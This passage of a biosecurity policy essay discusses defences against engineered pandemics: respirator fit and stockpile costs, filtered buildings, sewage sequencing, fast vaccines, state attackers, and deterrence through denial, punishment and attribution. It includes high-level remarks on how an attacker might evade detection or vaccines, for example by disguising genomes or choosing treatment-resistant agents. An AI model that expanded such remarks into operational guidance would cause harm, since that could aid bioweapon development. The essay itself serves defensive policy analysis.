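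Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023) disagree about the fit. In *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, they argue that most users would not get even tenfold protection without individual fit testing, which nobody could organise for tens of millions of workers. They also say that tight masks give over 90% of long-term wearers headaches or skin trouble. They want powered respirators, which blow clean air into a hood or mask so that air leaks out rather than in. *The four pillars*, a written version of Snyder-Beattie's plan, prices today's powered models at roughly $600 to $2,500. Gopal and colleagues hope for a comfortable one at about $200.

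How much this disagreement matters depends on what the masks are for. Gopal and colleagues describe a "wildfire" pandemic, in which each patient would infect more than 5.5 others if nobody took precautions, and more than a fifth of patients would die. Suppose masks cut a wearer's chance of infection by a factor *F*, and people wear them during a share *w* of the contacts that would spread the disease. Each patient then infects

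*R* = 5.5 × (1 − *w* + *w*/*F*)

other people, and the outbreak shrinks if *R* is below 1.

| Share of risky contacts with a mask on | *R* with tenfold protection | *R* with hundredfold protection |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.54 | 1.14 |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.33 |

In this simple model, getting people to wear a mediocre mask nearly all the time does more than giving them an excellent one that they often take off. Comfort may therefore matter as much as filtration. But a power-plant operator deciding whether to go to work cares about personal risk, and tenfold protection may not persuade someone who could bring a deadly disease home. Gopal and colleagues think society could collapse because too many such workers stayed away, even while cases were falling.

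They would therefore protect the people who provide food, water, power and law enforcement first, then those who make spare parts and repair equipment. Everyone else could stay at home until more masks arrived. Doctors and nurses would come after both groups if supplies were short, because a society can survive for a while without hospitals but not without water. That order is logical, but a government would find it very hard to defend in public.

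A trial of how well masks seal after eight or ten hours of work could settle much of the argument about fit. Snyder-Beattie admits that nobody has properly checked this. *Request for proposals biosecurity*, from his employer, now called Coefficient Giving, lists a cheap device for measuring particles inside a respirator among the projects the organisation might fund. Governments should pay for such a trial before they order tens of millions of masks, since it would cost very little compared with the order.

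### What the masks would cost

An elastomeric respirator costs about $50 today. Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident that mass production and cheaper silicone could cut the price to $10, and hopes for $5. The United States has about 50 million essential workers and 340 million people.

| Price per respirator | 50 million essential workers | Everyone in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $250 million | $1.7 billion |
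| $10 | $500 million | $3.4 billion |
| $50 (today's price) | $2.5 billion | $17 billion |
| $200 (target for a powered model) | $10 billion | $68 billion |

If $10 masks last 20 years, supplying them would cost $25 million a year for essential workers or $170 million a year for the whole country. Snyder-Beattie compares this with American missile defence, which costs about $10 billion a year. The table leaves out warehouses, spare filters, delivery and masks that would fit nobody, so the cost would be higher, but probably still far less than that of missile defence.

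Other estimates of the need are similar. *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus and colleagues, 2024) cites research by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that put the need at 58 million elastomeric respirators, enough to protect American essential workers for 150 days. Gryphon also suggested that a tenth of any stockpile should be powered models, for people whom the ordinary kind doesn't suit, such as those with beards, which break the seal.

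The United States has far fewer respirators than its essential workers would need in an extreme pandemic. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* calculates that the 540 million disposable N95 masks in the national stockpile in 2022 would have lasted essential workers about ten days, at one mask a day. Most stockpiled respirators are foreign-made and disposable, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Reusable respirators are needed in the Strategic National Stockpile* (2025), and manufacturers can take months to increase production. *Developing Contingency Plans to Protect Vital Sectors in Extreme Pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2026) simulated the first three months of an extreme pandemic and also found that demand would far exceed American stocks. As a fallback, it suggests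 sharing out existing masks, changing shifts, cleaning workplace air and housing workers on site.

Disposable masks aren't even cheaper in an emergency. Walker and colleagues report estimates that N95s for a pandemic year would cost $62.50 to $392.50 per person, compared with $30 to $180 for an elastomeric mask. The obstacle to stockpiling masks is partly bureaucratic. The national stockpile has traditionally held products with no commercial market, such as vaccines for rare threats, and has no specific mandate to hold protective equipment. Officials bought masks with emergency money, which has run out.

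The federal budget puts medicine first. In 2026 the stockpile received $1 billion. BARDA, the agency that pays companies to develop medical countermeasures, received $1.05 billion, and Project BioShield, which buys them, received $850 million. The *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, proposes cutting BARDA to $654 million, though about $105 million of that cut is salaries that would move to another budget line. It would also end a $240 million programme that helps hospitals prepare for emergencies.

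*Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports a request of $33.2 billion for BARDA over three years, compared with the $5.3 billion it would get at 2026 levels. A $10 respirator for every American would cost about a tenth of that request. The agencies do lack money, and ASPR (2026) says the stockpile's budget hasn't kept pace with the medicines it is supposed to hold. But a government that expects an unfamiliar agent next should buy respirators for essential workers before it adds another product against a known disease.

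### Cleaner buildings

People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep, so they need places with clean air. The simplest method is to blow air in through a filter, which also keeps unfiltered air from leaking in through cracks. Laboratories already keep mice without working immune systems alive this way. According to Snyder-Beattie, about 60% of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a high-grade filter, and people could improvise filters from household insulation.

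Another option is vapour from glycol, the chemical in theatrical fog. It kills airborne germs at concentrations too low to see. Experiments in the 1940s, some of them in military barracks, cut airborne germs by a factor of up to 10,000. Snyder-Beattie expects a factor of about 30 in an ordinary building, because fresh air keeps diluting the vapour. American industry already makes large amounts of a suitable glycol, which is used to process natural gas.

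Gopal and colleagues prefer germicidal light. They report that 222-nanometre ultraviolet light, kept within North American workplace limits, can inactivate 90% of airborne viruses in a minute, and it barely penetrates human skin. Stronger light would work better, but researchers still have to show that it is safe. The lamps are also expensive, and Snyder-Beattie doubts that anyone could install them everywhere within two years.

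Buildings are the least tested part of the plan. Snyder-Beattie says the improvised methods work "on paper" and that nobody is working on them full time. The first step should therefore be to fund a small team to try them in real houses and write instructions, which would cost far less than equipping a country. Lamps and ventilation could follow more gradually and recover some of their cost in peacetime by reducing ordinary illness. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that infectious disease costs American employers $300 billion a year in lost productivity.

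### Earlier warning

Doctors usually discover a new disease when patients with odd symptoms turn up in hospital. This can work quickly, as it did when scientists in Wuhan sequenced the COVID-19 virus within two weeks of the first known cluster of cases. But it would fail against a disease that, like HIV, spread for years before making anyone ill.

Metagenomic sequencing could close this gap. A laboratory reads all the genetic material in a sample of sewage or a batch of nasal swabs, without deciding beforehand what to look for. Computers then search for sequences that become more common each week. An attacker could disguise an agent's genome so that it matched nothing on a watch list. But any agent that causes a pandemic has to multiply, so Gopal and colleagues think a search for growth would be much harder to evade.

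The Nucleic Acid Observatory, an American project with about ten people working on early detection, samples sewage at more than 20 sites. In 2025 Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of the year it could detect a new agent before 1% of the population had caught it. By then, up to 3.4 million Americans could be infected. Detecting the agent at 0.1% would take roughly ten times as much sequencing and, if infections doubled every three days, would give only about ten days' more warning.

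Ten days could be valuable against a fast disease, but hospitals would probably notice one anyway. Sequencing matters most for a slow disease, which might otherwise go unnoticed for years. The weak point then is persuasion. Gopal and colleagues doubt that elected leaders would impose costly restrictions before anyone had been hospitalised or died. They suggest recruiting respected doctors and scientists in advance to judge the evidence and explain it to the public.

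Early warning is also useful under the other views of the treaty, because a record of where an agent first appeared would help investigators trace its source. If defence and attribution ever compete for money, sequencing is a good use of it because it helps with both.

### Vaccines in 100 days

Vaccines and drugs are the only defence that could let people take their masks off for good. COVID-19 vaccines took 586 days to develop and deliver to a billion people, and they still saved an estimated 20 million lives in 2021. Vaccine developers now aim to have a vaccine 100 days after identifying a new threat. The United States aims to make one widely available domestically within 130 days of sequencing the agent.

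Coller argues for developing vaccines quickly. Once scientists know an agent's genome, they can design an mRNA vaccine in hours, and a factory can switch from one vaccine to another by changing only the genetic sequence. He imagines warships making their own vaccines at sea. Attackers could once count on having months before a vaccine arrived, but he argues that with mRNA they can no longer predict how long a weapon will stay useful.

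The objection is that even 100 days is too long. The Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its sequencing. By Snyder-Beattie's figures, it reached about 80% of China's population in six weeks. The attack Esvelt fears, a release in several places at once, would leave even less time. Trials and manufacture also remain slow, and Coller himself says detection and deployment are harder problems than design.

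Developing a vaccine quickly also doesn't guarantee that it will work. Scientists have tried for 40 years to make an HIV vaccine without success, partly because the virus attacks the immune cells that a vaccine relies on. Bacteria are generally harder to vaccinate against than viruses, and Soviet scientists worked on agents that could defeat vaccines and antibiotics. Unlike natural evolution, an attacker can choose an agent because it resists treatment.

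Masks largely resolve the objection about time. Suppose 1,000 people are infected and each new round of infections comes five days after the last. If each patient infects 5.5 others, the fifth round, on day 25, could bring about 5 million new infections. If masks cut the 5.5 to 1.14, the table's figure for good masks worn 80% of the time, there would be about 33,000 new infections per round after 130 days. A vaccine that arrived then could still protect nearly everyone. Fast vaccines are therefore worth paying for, but a country that buys them without masks is relying on the next agent to spread slowly.

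Snyder-Beattie is more optimistic about drugs in the long run. His hypothesis is that there should always be some molecule that can jam an agent that copies itself, because copying requires taking in molecules and using delicate machinery. The defender can also study the agent before choosing the drug. However, nobody can yet design, test and mass-produce a new drug in weeks.

### When the attacker is a state

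Most of these plans are meant to protect against terrorists, accidents and rogue AI systems as well as governments. A state would be harder to defend against in several ways.

A state that used a bioweapon could attack again. Snyder-Beattie assumes that powerful countries would quickly stop any such state, which is plausible for a small country but much less so for Russia, which has nuclear weapons. Repeated attacks would favour masks over vaccines, because a respirator works equally well against a second agent, while each new agent may need a new vaccine. Countries would need to stockpile more spare filters, though, and have domestic factories to make them.

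A state could also study its rival's defences. Its scientists can find out which vaccines the rival has and choose an agent they don't cover. Buying the rival's respirator helps much less, because switching agents doesn't defeat a filter. The rival's habits are easier to exploit than its equipment, since people tire of masks and eventually take them off.

A biological attack might come with a nuclear one. Snyder-Beattie admits that his plan would not work well in that case, although masks already in people's homes would still work and help against radioactive dust. Cyberattacks on power and water would cause similar problems.

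On the battlefield, a government might use an agent that doesn't pass from person to person. Sewage monitoring would then give little warning, because everyone would fall ill from the same release, and soldiers would need to be wearing masks when the agent reached them. A strategy published by War on the Rocks proposes better protective gear for troops and continuous genetic sequencing on ships, at bases and around major cities. Armed forces can order people to carry masks and train with them. But wearing a mask for weeks makes any job harder, and an enemy might benefit just from forcing soldiers to do so.

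Respirators don't protect crops or livestock, which a state might attack to damage an economy without killing anyone. To examine the worst case, Snyder-Beattie asked a researcher to assume that every crop died at once and could never grow again. The United States had about 18 months of food, much of it animal feed, and many European countries had closer to six. The researcher estimated that factories growing edible bacteria on natural gas could then feed Americans for 500 years, at a cost of around $500 billion. A real attack on farming would probably be far smaller, and farmers could switch crops. Veterinary services and food reserves would deal with such an attack better than anything in the four pillars.

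A state programme could also start a pandemic by accident. Gopal and colleagues estimate that if a government worked with a wildfire agent, the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic would mostly be in the single-digit percentages. The range is rough because they base it on infections in civilian laboratories and past releases from weapons programmes. Threats of punishment can't do much to prevent accidents, but masks would work as well in an accidental pandemic as in an attack.

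### Who has the advantage

Many people assume that attackers have the upper hand in biology. Snyder-Beattie separates two meanings of this.

One consideration is the cost to each side. The American smallpox vaccine stockpile cost over $1 billion, while a researcher made a related virus for about $100,000, a ratio of 10,000 to 1. Even if evading controls and hiring experts made the attacker's work ten times as expensive, the ratio would be 1,000 to 1. But this comparison exaggerates the defender's disadvantage, because a virus in a laboratory isn't a weapon, and the Soviet Union spent billions trying to turn viruses into weapons. It also uses a vaccine that works against only one disease, whereas a respirator costs the same however many agents an enemy develops.

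The other question is whether any amount of spending can make defence succeed. For most of the nuclear age, none could have protected a city from a determined nuclear attack. Snyder-Beattie thinks biological defence is different because an agent has to reach people physically. An attacker who can put anything into a sealed box with one person inside will probably kill that person. But if ten people sit in ten connected boxes and the attacker can reach only the first, the defender can put up walls and save the other nine.

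The cost ratio matters most for small groups, which could never afford a Soviet-style programme. States have seldom lacked the money, so against them it matters more whether the defence works at all. A rich country can accept paying more than its attacker if it ends up protected. Poor countries may not be able to, and Snyder-Beattie cautiously estimates that a mask for everyone on Earth would cost $100 billion. A state that couldn't harm a well-protected rival might still harm that rival's poorer allies.

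### Denial and punishment

A state has territory, leaders and trade to lose, so other countries can threaten it in ways that would not deter a doomsday cult. *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence*, published in March 2026 by the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction at the US National Defense University, examines how to use this leverage. American policy has relied mainly on denial, through vaccines, surveillance and emergency response. In a follow-up for INSS, Diane DiEuliis, who co-wrote the framework, and James Giordano argue that denial is necessary but not sufficient, because it only starts to work after an attack and penalises the attacker too little.

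They want to add "disruption", which means interfering with a programme through sanctions, intelligence operations, export controls and cyberattacks. They also want to reduce a rival's capacity over time, for example by restricting its access to equipment and its scientists' access to foreign universities. They would back both with a clear policy on diplomatic, economic or military responses to an attack.

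The argument for penalising attackers is sound but incomplete. A government loses little by trying an attack if failure brings no penalty. But disrupting programmes requires the United States to know which states have them, and most states flagged by a screening system would probably be innocent. Giving a respirator to someone who doesn't need it does no harm, whereas a cyberattack on a lawful vaccine factory could kill people and give other governments a reason to arm. DiEuliis and Giordano themselves warn that pressure could lead states to hide their programmes more carefully or hold back useful research.

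The study's launch suggests that denial is still the easier policy to agree on. The launch panel focused on a "denial defense" coordinated across the whole government, according to DTRA, the Pentagon agency that sponsored the study.

Punishment after an attack depends on attribution, and even the modest deterrent effect that Lewis expects assumes that investigators can identify the attacker reliably. The dispute over COVID-19's origin shows how hard it can be to trace an outbreak, even years later. In open war the attacker is usually obvious, so attribution matters most for covert attacks, which also leave the least evidence.

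Nuclear threats are a poor answer to biological weapons. The United States, Britain, France and Russia reserve the right to use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks. Eva Siegmann argues in her commentary for the European Leadership Network that such threats rely on quick and certain attribution, and that extending them to biological attacks would weaken the taboo against nuclear use. She would rather use the BWC's consultations to scrutinise suspected states, and combine this with early detection and stockpiles of protective equipment.

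Her second objection is a matter of judgement, since the American warnings to Iraq in 1991 may have helped to prevent an attack. Her first objection is harder to answer. No sane government would use a nuclear weapon against a country that its experts thought was 70% likely to be guilty, and an attacker knows this. But it might expel diplomats, freeze assets or demand an inspection on the same evidence. Governments that want attribution to deter attacks should therefore agree beforehand on lesser penalties that they would actually impose when the evidence is uncertain.
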